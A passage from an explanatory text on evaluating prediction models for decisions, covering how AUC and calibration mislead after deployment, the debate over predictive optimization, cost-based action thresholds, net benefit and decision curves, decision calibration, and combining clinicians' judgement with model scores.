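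$\text{AUC}_{\text{after}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{80}{90} + \frac{90}{110}\right) \approx 0.85$

Thirty more people died because the doctors withdrew a treatment that worked. Withdrawing it also widened the gap between the groups, which made them easier to tell apart and raised the AUC. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a more realistic, though still hypothetical, example. A hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer receive it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital now treats the patients who benefit least. They point out that doctors already use prognostic scores in small-cell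 lung cancer to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook, though this doesn't show that such policies have done harm.

The researchers also simulated many combinations of patients and treatments. Harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment was beneficial on average. In other simulations, a policy helped patients and the AUC fell, so a hospital might withdraw a useful model because its performance seemed to be getting worse. What a change in the AUC means depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

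| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everybody | Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat nobody | Treat patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everybody | Treat patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

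The invented case above belongs in the last row. The table holds for a simplified setting, in which patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic and doctors used to treat either everybody or nobody. Most hospitals treat some patients and not others, a case the researchers leave to future work, so a hospital can't look up its own result in the table. It still has good reason not to take a rising AUC as proof of success.

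Calibration behaves differently. For a group of patients with characteristic $x$, the change in the rate of the outcome is

$\mu_f(x) - \mu_0(x) = \left(\pi_f(x) - \pi_0(x)\right)\left(p_1(x) - p_0(x)\right)$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_f$ are the rates before and after doctors start using the model, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_f$ are 1 if doctors treat the group and 0 if they don't, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the rates with and without treatment. For group B, the policy changes by −1 and treatment adds 30 percentage points to survival, so survival falls by 30 points. The model still predicts 40% when the true figure is 10%, so it is no longer calibrated.

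A model calibrated on the old records therefore stays calibrated only if, in every group, doctors treat patients as before or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. But poor calibration after deployment doesn't prove harm. If doctors start treating patients like Y and their risk falls from 20% to 10%, the old prediction of 20% is wrong because the treatment worked.

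The result concerns decisions that are meant to change the predicted outcome. It doesn't apply to umbrella decisions. For example, a clinician can use a cancer score to choose patients for biopsy without changing who has cancer, so the score can stay calibrated and still be valuable. "Not useful" is also too strong as a general verdict. If doctors stop giving a treatment that never affected survival, patients avoid its side effects, though survival and calibration stay the same.

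Child welfare screening is a harder case, because investigating a family can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. The authorities normally remove a child only after an investigation, so a high score that prompts one also makes removal more likely. But an investigation can also lead to services that reduce the risk. Coston and colleagues warn that a model trained on the records of families who received these services may rate similar families as low risk. Screeners who follow the model would then turn away families whom an investigation could have helped.

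### The dispute over predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that problems like these are common enough to put the burden of proof on developers. Predictive optimization is the paper's term for decision-making algorithms that use machine learning to predict an individual's future. One example is COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will reoffend.

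Vendors sell such systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues identify seven recurring flaws that undermine these claims and are hard to fix by technical means. Two of the flaws are that the predicted outcome may not match the decision's goal, and that predicting an outcome doesn't show how to change it. The other five are that the training data may come from people unlike those the system will judge, social outcomes can be predicted only to a limited extent, the system may perform worse for some groups, its decisions are hard to contest, and people have an incentive to game it. They conclude that any such system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws.

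In the 2024 journal version, based on a review of 387 reports, articles and other documents, Wang and colleagues argue that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms". This form of the criticism is easier to test because it judges predictive optimization by the benefits its developers claim.

The evidence in favour of statistical prediction is surprisingly consistent. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, traces it to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied parole in Illinois. Burgess gave each prisoner one point for each favourable factor out of 21, such as age and work history. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

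Burgess also compared his method with the judgement of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. Predictions that a man would keep to the terms of his parole were right 86% of the time for the score, and 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Predictions that a man would violate parole were right 51% of the time for the score, and 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the score gave a prediction for everyone.

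In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed this and other studies and concluded that statistical prediction was never worse than clinical judgement on a certain kind of problem. Later reviews largely support his conclusion. In 2000, Grove and co-workers examined 136 predictions. Mechanical rules were more accurate by at least five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and clinicians were substantially better in less than 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 predictions, statistical methods did better in 52% and clinicians in 10%.

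Recht argues that this result is almost guaranteed by the way Meehl set up the comparison. The question must have a small set of possible answers, the clinician and the rule must have the same machine-readable data, and the researchers must judge both by their average score. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the people with identical data have the outcome. If $S(p,1)$ is the score for predicting $p$ when the outcome occurs and $S(p,0)$ is the score when it does not, then the average score for this group is

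$q\,S(p,1) + (1-q)\,S(p,0)$

The best prediction therefore depends only on $q$ and the scoring method. If predictions are scored by squared error, the best prediction is $q$ itself. For patients with a true rate of 14%, always predicting 14% gives an average squared error of 0.120, while always predicting 10% gives 0.122. The difference is small, but no prediction based on the same data can do better than 14%. A good statistical rule estimates $q$. A clinician can beat it only by estimating $q$ better or by having private information, which Meehl's conditions rule out.

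Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that once people agree on the measure of success, the measure determines the best procedure. His argument explains why statistical rules do so well, but it applies only after someone has chosen the outcome and the data, so it can't establish that health care costs were worth predicting. A rule could predict which pneumonia patients will die under current care more accurately than any doctor and still be dangerous to use in deciding whom to send home. Past rates show what an action will do only if the people who received it were similar to those now being considered for it.

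Rejecting the algorithm doesn't remove these problems. A judge without a risk score also learns about reoffending mainly from arrests, and a doctor's impression that asthma patients recover well from pneumonia may come from watching them receive intensive care. Burgess hoped that his score would make parole fairer and less political. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing a model with what the organisation would do without it, such as relying on a judge's discretion or simple priority rules. It is reasonable to demand that developers justify a model before anyone uses it, but the alternative should pass the same checks.

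Wang and colleagues, whom Recht quotes, also object that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem does not help anyone discover better interventions. A defendant who is likely to miss his court date might need a reminder or a lift rather than detention. A more accurate score would not reveal this, nor would a more accurate judge if the only options were release and detention.

Recht does not want statistical rules to replace professional judgement everywhere either. Rules become less accurate as the population changes, and practitioners who defer to them too often can lose their expertise. He also argues that the people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average, and that a doctor or judge may consider benefits that the score leaves out.

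### When more capacity is worth more than a better model

An agency with a sound target and an effective programme still has to decide whether to spend its money on a better model or on helping more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two for agencies that screen people in order to find those in greatest need. They measure success by the share of this group that the agency screens, and define a prediction-access ratio:

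$\text{PAR} = \frac{\text{gain from screening more people}}{\text{gain from better prediction}}$

If the ratio is 2, a given increase in capacity lets the agency find twice as many additional people in need as a given improvement in the model does. The agency should then expand its capacity unless that costs more than twice as much as improving the model.

The researchers tested this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions of this kind. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted over a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Screening the tenth of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would find 28% of the long-term unemployed, and screening a quarter would find 56%. An office with just enough places for all the long-term unemployed would have to screen about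 another 25% of all jobseekers to reach three-quarters of them.

In a simplified mathematical model, small increases in capacity helped more than equal improvements in prediction under most realistic conditions. Better prediction helped more mainly when the existing model explained almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Results from the German data were broadly similar. A simple decision tree that fits on a sheet of paper identified only 1% to 8% fewer of the people in need than the complex model did, so an office might do better to use the tree and hire more caseworkers with the savings.

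Whether this is true for a particular office depends on its costs, since screening another 10% of jobseekers could take many interviews. The analysis also assumes that screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm, which is plausible for an employment office but not for an agency that investigates parents. Finally, the analysis measures how many people in need the office finds, not how many it helps. The jobseekers with the longest expected unemployment could resemble patient X, with high risk and little to gain from the office's programme.

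Waiting for a more accurate prediction can also reduce how much support achieves. In *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) model an agency that learns more about each person over time while some people drop out. Suppose a student has a 20% chance of leaving school each term, and support would reduce that chance to zero. With five terms left, her chance of leaving without support is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. With two terms left it is 36%, so the same support achieves much less.

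Waiting can even make the ranking worse. The students at highest risk are the easiest to identify, but they also tend to leave first. Those who remain are harder to tell apart, and the extra data may not make up for this. The effect is stronger when students' risks differ widely. The model shows that more data can lead to worse decisions, but a school can't use it to choose a term, because it assumes that each student's risk stays constant until she receives support.

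In 2012 Wisconsin launched the Dropout Early Warning System to reduce racial disparities in achievement and help more students graduate. The system, which ran until 2023, used over 40 facts about each student to predict dropout, but it gave schools no guidance on how to act on the scores. Juan Carlos Perdomo, who also worked on the German study, and his co-workers examined the system's effects in 2023. According to Liu and colleagues, their observational study suggested that it had weak or no effects on student success.

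Schools want to prevent dropout, so the choice of target was not obviously the problem. But a high score didn't show whether a student would stay if helped, or what help to offer. Teachers may also have already known which students were struggling, or had no time to do more for them. We can't tell from the overall result which of these explanations apply.

Georgia State University had more success with a programme that used data to guide the advice it gave students. Liu and colleagues report that it raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. The trial tested the whole programme, so it doesn't show how much the data contributed, and university students differ from schoolchildren. But the students in Georgia got advice as well as a prediction, while the schools in Wisconsin had to work out for themselves what to do about a score.

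## Turning a probability into an action

The Wisconsin schools had scores but no rule for acting on them. An organisation can work out a rule beforehand if its staff can judge how bad it is to miss a person who needed help, compared with intervening for a person who did not. That judgement determines the action threshold, the predicted probability above which acting has the higher expected value.

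### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the clinic's doctors agree that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as doing a needless biopsy. Give the needless biopsy a cost of 1 and the missed cancer a cost of 9. The units are arbitrary, because only the ratio matters. If the probability of cancer is $p$, waiting does harm only if the patient has cancer, so its expected cost is $9p$. A biopsy is needless only if she doesn't, so its expected cost is $1-p$. The two are equal when

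$9p = 1 - p, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{1}{1+9} = 10\%$

For the patient at 14%, waiting has an expected harm of 0.14 × 9 = 1.26 and a biopsy has an expected harm of 0.86 × 1 = 0.86, so she should have the biopsy. More generally, if a miss is $k$ times as bad as a needless intervention, the probability threshold for intervening is $1/(1+k)$.

The 9 is easy to get wrong because a biopsy also harms a woman who has cancer. If every biopsy does 1 unit of harm and an undetected cancer does 10, a biopsy that finds the cancer prevents 10 units and adds 1, and the difference of 9 goes into the formula. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, express the same preference as the number of biopsies a doctor would do to find one cancer, which doctors may find more natural. A doctor who would do ten accepts nine unnecessary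 ones, so her threshold is 10%.

The advice for the same patient changes with the ratio:

| How bad is a missed cancer, compared with a needless biopsy? | Threshold | Cost of waiting at 14% | Cost of a biopsy at 14% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 0.14 | 0.86 | Wait |
| 4 times as bad | 20% | 0.56 | 0.86 | Wait |
| 9 times | 10% | 1.26 | 0.86 | Biopsy |
| 19 times | 5% | 2.66 | 0.86 | Biopsy |
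| 49 times | 2% | 6.86 | 0.86 | Biopsy |

Few doctors would defend the first row, but anyone who judges a model by its accuracy (the share of cases it classifies correctly) is using it, because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a needless biopsy as equal mistakes. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, where more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classification reported it.

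### When people disagree about the costs

Doctors can disagree about how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy and still recommend the same thing. For a patient with a 14% chance of cancer, a biopsy is better than waiting if a missed cancer is more than about six times (0.86/0.14) as bad as a needless biopsy. A doctor who thinks it is nine times as bad and a colleague who thinks it is thirty times as bad can therefore both recommend the biopsy.

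When the disagreement does matter, evidence can sometimes narrow it. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that reduces everyone's risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. A patient with a 10% risk gains one percentage point and loses one, so 10% is the threshold. If the drug reduced the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. (This assumes the same proportional reduction for everyone, which the clinic would have to check.)

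Other differences are matters of value. A man with young children may want any lethal cancer found early, while an older man may dread the procedure more than the disease. The threshold should differ between them for that reason, not because one happened to see a more cautious doctor. A hospital could set a default, state the ratio of harms behind it and let patients depart from it. Vickers and colleagues suggest finding the default by starting from risks at which everyone agrees, such as 2% and 98%, and moving inwards until the doctor is no longer sure. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, a guide for medical readers, recommends asking about common medical practice.

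Even then, experts may disagree about the threshold. Doctors prescribe tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer in women whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and Flores and colleagues found thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3% in use. The lowest implies that missing a woman who will get cancer is 59 times as bad as treating one who won't, and the highest implies that it is 32 times as bad. A woman with a 2.5% risk would get the drug under the first two thresholds but not the third.

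*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes a decision as a list of possible actions, a list of possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a utility (a number for how good the result is) for every combination of action and state. When people can't agree on the utilities, the paper proposes repeating the calculation for a class of them and looking at the worst case. A hospital can use this to check whether its choice of tool depends on the disagreement, but it doesn't settle what a doctor should do for the woman at 2.5%.

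### How miscalibration reverses the decision

This arithmetic assumes that the 14% is correct. Suppose the model predicts twice everyone's true risk, so that only 7 of every 100 patients with this score have cancer. The expected harm is then 0.07 × 9 = 0.63 from waiting and 0.93 from a biopsy, so the patient should wait. A doctor who trusts the score and applies her 10% threshold is in effect acting at a true risk of 5%, as if a missed cancer were nineteen times as bad as a needless biopsy, when she meant to treat it as nine times as bad. She couldn't detect the problem from the AUC, because doubling every risk leaves the patients in the same order.

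The clinic could halve the scores or raise its cut-off to 20%. The two fixes are equivalent for that one decision, and Flores and colleagues cite a proof and experiments that show this. But the raised cut-off suits only people who share the clinic's cost ratio, so it is usually better to correct the scores, which patients with other ratios can also use.

The conflict between ranking and calibration comes up in practice. Robert Nam and co-workers compared two models for deciding which men with raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, should have a biopsy. According to *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (2023), one model ranked patients better (AUC 0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. To choose between them, a urologist has to compare the decisions each would lead to.

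### Net benefit and decision curves

A hospital can compare models, or compare a model with having none, by adding up the harm from the decisions each would lead to. For example, a hospital might have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer. At the 10% threshold, the model flags 250 of them, including 80 of those with cancer. If doctors follow it, they do 170 needless biopsies and miss 20 cancers. A missed cancer counts as 9 needless biopsies at this threshold, so the total harm is 170 + 20 × 9 = 350. The total would be 900 if doctors did a biopsy on everyone, because 900 biopsies would be needless, and also 900 if they did none, because they would miss all 100 cancers.

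Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a measure that makes the same comparison in units of disease found. Its name is net benefit:

$\text{NB} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$

Here $TP$ is the number of flagged patients who have the disease, $FP$ the number of flagged patients who don't, $n$ the number of patients and $t$ the threshold. The last factor works like an exchange rate. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine needless biopsies cancel out one cancer found. For the imaginary clinic,

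$\text{NB} = 0.080 - 0.170 \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 0.061$

This is equivalent to finding 61 cancers per 1,000 patients with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying nobody always has a net benefit of zero. Biopsying everyone also has a net benefit of zero here, 0.100 − 0.900 × (0.1/0.9), but only because the threshold equals the share of patients who have cancer.

If the clinic currently biopsies everyone, its doctors may prefer to know how many biopsies the model would save. Compared with that policy, the model avoids 730 needless biopsies per 1,000 patients but misses 20 cancers. Counting each missed cancer as nine needless biopsies leaves a net saving of 550. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) distinguishes the net benefit for the treated (here 0.061) from the net benefit for the untreated (here 550 per 1,000). The two measures always favor the same model.

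A decision curve plots net benefit at every threshold a reasonable person might hold. The table gives four points on the curve for the imaginary clinic.

| Threshold | Patients flagged | Cancers among them | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of a biopsy for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 99 | 0.087 | 0.082 |
| 5% | 450 | 93 | 0.074 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 250 | 80 | 0.061 | 0 |
| 20% | 110 | 55 | 0.041 | −0.125 |

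The model is best in every row, so doctors whose thresholds lie anywhere from 2% to 20% can use it without first agreeing on one. At 2% the model adds little, because doctors that worried about cancer could biopsy everyone and do almost as well. The model's lead over the next best policy is largest at 10%, but Vickers and colleagues describe choosing a threshold for that reason as a frequent and fundamental misunderstanding. The threshold depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary biopsy, and the curve shows whether the model helps people who hold that threshold. A related mistake, according to *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis*, is to plot thresholds that nobody would hold for the decision in question.

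The benefit is more modest for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model from the first section. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving every woman advanced surgery. The difference is equivalent to avoiding about 13 operations per 100 women, which is useful but less than the model's high AUC might suggest. Almost half of these women had cancer, so operating on all of them was already a fairly good policy at that threshold.

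### Objections to net benefit

Statisticians have argued over net benefit since its introduction, partly because papers that use it seldom report statistical significance. Vickers and colleagues reply that someone hurrying home should take the bus that has been faster on average, even if the difference isn't significant. That is right when the choice must be made now and switching takes no money or effort. But a hospital that would have to buy software and retrain staff could collect more data first, and to decide whether to do that, it needs to know how uncertain the estimate is. Vickers and colleagues accept that confidence intervals can help with that decision.

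Another complaint is that the formula ignores the trouble of using the model. The analyst can easily correct for this by asking how many patients a doctor would test to find one cancer, if the test were perfect, and subtracting one divided by that number from the net benefit. If the answer is 50, the imaginary model's net benefit falls from 0.061 to 0.041.

The most technical objection is that averaging a model's net benefit over patients with different thresholds is valid only under special assumptions, as Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*. A clinic might want such an average if one model has the higher net benefit at a threshold of 5%, another has the higher net benefit at 15%, and its patients' thresholds lie in between. Net benefit gives every cancer found a value of 1, whatever the threshold, but thresholds often differ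 because the value of finding the disease differs. For example, younger men may have a lower threshold for prostate biopsy because they have more years of life to gain, so a cancer found in a younger man should count for more.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. It equals the expected loss from the resulting decisions, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 100%. Critics had objected that most of those thresholds are absurd for any given decision, so Flores and colleagues recommend averaging only over the plausible range. They tried this on four models of breast cancer risk, using the tamoxifen range of 1.66% to 3%. One model, which they had trained with a focus on the 2% threshold, had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others) but the lowest expected loss within the plausible range, by about 18%.

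The dispute does not arise at a single threshold, where Millard and colleagues prove that net benefit and the corresponding Brier measure always pick the same model. If one model is best at every plausible threshold, there is no need to average across thresholds. Millard and colleagues also suggest adding a line to the decision curve that shows the net benefit the same model would have if it were perfectly calibrated. A wide gap between the lines means that the hospital could gain a lot by recalibrating the model it already has. *The continuous net benefit*, a 2026 paper, extends net benefit to models that inform a range of decisions instead of one cut-off, and gives two examples from the prevention of cardiovascular disease.

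None of these measures replaces the others. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the distribution of predicted probabilities among people with and without the outcome.

### When there are too few places

The derivation so far assumes that the clinic can do every biopsy worth doing. Suppose it can do only 110 per 1,000 patients. It should biopsy the 110 patients with the highest scores, which puts the cut-off at 20% in the table above. The patient at 14% then doesn't get a biopsy, although it would still be worth more to her than waiting.

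With a cost ratio of nine, a biopsy for a patient with risk $p$ is worth $9p - (1-p)$, or $10p - 1$. That is 0.4 at a risk of 14% and 1 at 20%. The clinic can use these figures to argue for more places. In the imaginary clinic, 140 patients have scores between 10% and 20%, and 25 of them have cancer. If staff see only the label "below cut-off", they may think these patients are at low risk.

A clinic may have to raise the cut-off if it has too few places, but it shouldn't lower it to fill spare ones. A clinic with 400 places should still do only 250 biopsies, because for everyone else the expected harm exceeds the expected gain. As Flores and colleagues note, ranking measures are suitable only when more people would benefit than there are places. The AUC is useful in that case because the clinic needs to put patients in the right order, and it would choose the same ones if the model doubled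 every risk.

Patients arrive one at a time, so the clinic has to estimate from past months which cut-off score will fill its places. The cut-off may change with the season, and a patient with a score of 14% might get a biopsy in March but not in December. Staff should know that this difference reflects the waiting list. As with patients X and Y earlier, the people at highest risk may not benefit most.

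### More than two choices

The clinician may also be able to order a repeat scan and decide afterwards. The clinician still works out the expected loss of every action and chooses the action with the lowest. Suppose the loss from a repeat scan is 0.3 for a patient without cancer, because of the inconvenience, and 3 for a patient with cancer, mainly because the scan delays treatment.

| Action | Cost if no cancer | Cost if cancer | Expected cost at 14% |
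|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 9 | 1.26 |
| Repeat scan | 0.3 | 3 | 0.68 |
| Biopsy | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |

The scan is now the best choice, even though the patient and the harm of a missed cancer are the same as before. There are two thresholds instead of one. Waiting is best up to about 5%, a scan from there to about 19%, and a biopsy above that. Thresholds are valid only for the options used to calculate them, so a clinic that buys a new scanner should recalculate.

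Treatments for the same disease can also have different risk thresholds. Millard and colleagues give the example of two drugs that prevent fractures in people with osteoporosis. Teriparatide is more effective than bisphosphonates but more expensive, and it has the higher threshold.

### Decision calibration

With two possible outcomes, a hospital can check calibration by grouping patients with similar scores. A model that distinguishes seven skin conditions gives every patient seven probabilities, and very few patients share the same seven. The amount of data needed to check every combination grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose checking only the errors that could affect a decision. A model is decision calibrated for a set of decision-makers if

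$\mathbb{E}[c(a_X, \tilde{Y})] = \mathbb{E}[c(a_X, Y)]$

for each of them. Here $a_X$ is the action that a decision rule selects from the prediction for a patient with characteristics $X$, and $c$ gives the cost of that action for each outcome. $Y$ is the true outcome, while $\tilde{Y}$ is an imaginary outcome drawn from the predicted probabilities. In words, the average cost that a hospital would expect if it believed the model is the average cost it will actually pay.

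For the imaginary clinic, it would be enough for the predictions to average 32% among the 250 flagged patients, since 80 of them have cancer, and 2.7% among the other 750. Errors that cancel out within each group don't change the expected total of 350. For doctors with other thresholds, the average prediction in each group has to match that group's cancer rate wherever they divide the patients.

With decision calibration, a hospital can work out the average loss from its policy before it learns any outcomes, and it cannot reduce that loss by acting as if it had another decision-maker's losses. The algorithm for achieving decision calibration searches for the division of patients into action groups in which the average predictions are furthest from the outcomes, corrects the predictions in each group and repeats. The amount of data needed grows much more slowly than for full calibration if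 the number of actions is limited.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a public collection of skin lesion images. Before recalibration, a hospital choosing between treatment and no treatment would generally have incurred much higher losses than the model's predictions implied. After recalibration, the expected and actual losses nearly matched. In another test, with three actions and 500 randomly generated sets of losses, the method achieved most of its reduction in this gap within about five rounds of correction. The decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit was an accurate forecast of the losses, which is valuable to a hospital that may never learn what happened to some of its patients.

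The guarantee has three limits in clinical use. It applies to averages over a population, so a hospital can't use it to promise any one patient a good decision. A useless model can satisfy it, since a model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly decision calibrated. And it covers only people who act on the prediction alone. If the clinician combines the 14% with what she felt when she examined the lump, the guarantee no longer applies to her decision.

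Later work has been mostly mathematical. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration can require impractical amounts of computation, and proposes an alternative. Several papers from 2025 give stronger guarantees in terms of swap regret, which is how much lower a decision-maker's losses would have been if she had consistently replaced one action with another, such as waiting every time she ordered a biopsy. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves an upper limit on this regret that is small when the remaining calibration error is small, and that rises with the number of actions. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) and *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) extend these results to more complicated losses.

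*Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) summarises known results for predictions and outcomes that arrive one after another. For yes-or-no outcomes, some methods keep swap regret low for every decision-maker at once, and the total grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of decisions. When there are many possible outcomes, full calibration can take an exponential number of rounds. Ordinary calibration is therefore enough for the lump, which has a yes-or-no outcome. Decision calibration is worth the effort when a model has many possible outcomes and its users have few actions to choose from.

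### Score, band or recommendation

Once the clinic has a threshold, it has to decide how much of the calculation to show. The same prediction could appear on the screen in four ways:

| Display | What the clinician sees | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "14%" | The threshold and the costs behind it |
| Risk band | "High risk" | Where she is within the band, and why the band starts there |
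| Recommended action | "Biopsy" | The probability, the costs and how close the decision was |
| Action with its assumed costs | "Biopsy: 14% is above our threshold of 10%, which treats a missed cancer as 9 times as bad as a needless biopsy" | How reliable the 14% is, and any action left off the list |

Reporting only the probability is the most flexible option, since patients and doctors can apply their own thresholds, but it requires somebody to have one. Vickers and colleagues point out that if a model estimated a man's risk at 40% and nobody knew whether that was high or low, he and his doctor could not use it to decide. People also don't reliably choose in line with the probabilities they state, so a doctor with both a score and a threshold might still act inconsistently.

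Bands can be the worst of the four options. If "medium risk" runs from 5% to 20%, patients at 6% and 18% get the same label, even though only the second is above a 10% threshold for acting. Moving the edge of the band to 10% solves this for a single decision, but a patient considering two drugs with different thresholds needs two sets of bands. The Colorado child welfare score in effect has twenty bands, so screeners can't compare it with a probability threshold unless they also see the removal rate at each score.

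Showing only a recommended action saves time, which may justify it for an alarm about cardiac arrest. For the lump, the clinician needs the probability so that she can combine it with her own knowledge. If she thinks the lump is a cyst, that might be enough to bring a risk of 14% below the threshold, but probably not a risk of 60%, and she can't tell which risk the model predicted if she sees only "biopsy". The recommendation also relies on how the clinic weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy, and the patient may weigh them differently.

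When there are a few minutes to think, the best default is to state the recommended action along with how bad it assumes each possible error to be. The clinic could add the break-even ratio: "If you think a missed cancer is less than 6 times as bad, wait." The patient can then disagree with the values, or the doctor with the prediction, without having to argue about both. This recommendation is based on the arithmetic of the decision, so a clinic should still test whether its own staff and patients understand the longer message.

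## Working out how much weight a prediction deserves

A doctor who disagrees with a prediction has to decide how much to adjust it. Suppose she examines the patient who scored 14% and finds that the lump slides freely under her fingers, a sign the model did not use. Suppose 30% of cancers and 75% of harmless lumps slide like this. The likelihood ratio is how common a sign is in people with the disease divided by how common it is in people without it, which here is 30% / 75% = 0.4. A ratio of 1 would give her no reason to change the prediction, because the sign would be equally common in both groups.

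To combine the sign with the score, she converts the probability to odds, multiplies by the likelihood ratio and converts back:

$\frac{0.14}{0.86} = 0.163, \qquad 0.163 \times 0.4 = 0.065, \qquad \frac{0.065}{1 + 0.065} \approx 6\%$

This is Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence. The patient's 6% probability is below the 10% threshold, so the clinician should wait. If the model had predicted 60%, the same sign would have lowered her probability to only about 38%, and she should still have the biopsy.

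Few clinicians know the likelihood ratio of every sign they notice, but they can calculate the ratio a sign would need to move a probability past a given threshold. To lower a probability from 14% to below 10%, a sign needs a ratio under 0.68. The clinician therefore only has to judge whether sliding freely is at least one and a half times as common in harmless lumps as in cancers.

### Counting the same evidence twice

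Multiplying in this way is correct only if the sign is independent of the score both among patients with cancer and among patients without cancer. In each group, free movement must be as common at high scores as at low ones.

Suppose a nurse had already recorded the movement and the model had used it. The 14% would then already account for the sign. Without it, the odds would have been 0.163/0.4 = 0.407, or a risk of 29%. A clinician who applied the sign again would lower her estimate from 14% to 6% and skip a biopsy, even though 14% is above her threshold for doing one.

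Partial overlap is harder to notice. The model may have no input for movement, but lumps that slide freely may also tend to have smooth edges, which show up on the scan. Among patients with similar scans, the likelihood ratio for free movement might be 0.8 instead of 0.4, which would leave the risk at 11.5%, still above the threshold. So although a list of the model's inputs can prove that it used a fact, a fact may not be new information just because it is missing from the list.

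A hospital can measure the overlap between its clinicians' impressions and the model's score if the clinicians write down their impressions before anyone knows the result. For example, 100 past patients might all have scored about 14%. The clinicians suspected cancer in 40 of them, and 10 of those had it. They expected a harmless cyst in the other 60, and 4 of those had cancer. So when a patient has this score and the clinician expects a cyst, the risk is 4 in 60, or about 7%. The hospital doesn't have to estimate a likelihood ratio, and because all the patients had the same score, the comparison already allows for evidence that the clinicians and the model shared. If the cancer rate had been 14% in both groups, the clinicians' impressions would have added nothing to the score.

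*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) develops this idea into a general method for measuring whether human and AI decisions each contain information that the other does not use. The hospital would need a lot of records, though. With a rate of 4 in 60 patients, the true risk could be anywhere from about 3% to 16%, on either side of the threshold. The hospital would also have to follow up the patients who never had a biopsy, or it would miss any cancers among them.

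Overlapping evidence also matters when a person and a model agree. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, her chance of having the disease is 6.5%. If both flag her using independent evidence, it is 83.1%. But if both read the same X-ray and make the same mistakes, it is still 6.5%, and a doctor who treated the two flags as independent would overestimate the risk more than twelvefold.

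Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues study it with a mathematical model in which the person and the AI draw on a common pool of clues. They define an overlap coefficient:

$\lambda = \frac{\text{clues used by the AI that the person already has}}{\text{all clues used by the AI}}$

Suppose a doctor is estimating how many days a patient will stay in hospital. She has four equally reliable clues, and her general experience is worth as much as one more clue. She then receives an AI estimate based on two clues. The table uses the paper's formulas to give the average squared error in this case, on a scale where general experience alone would score 1.

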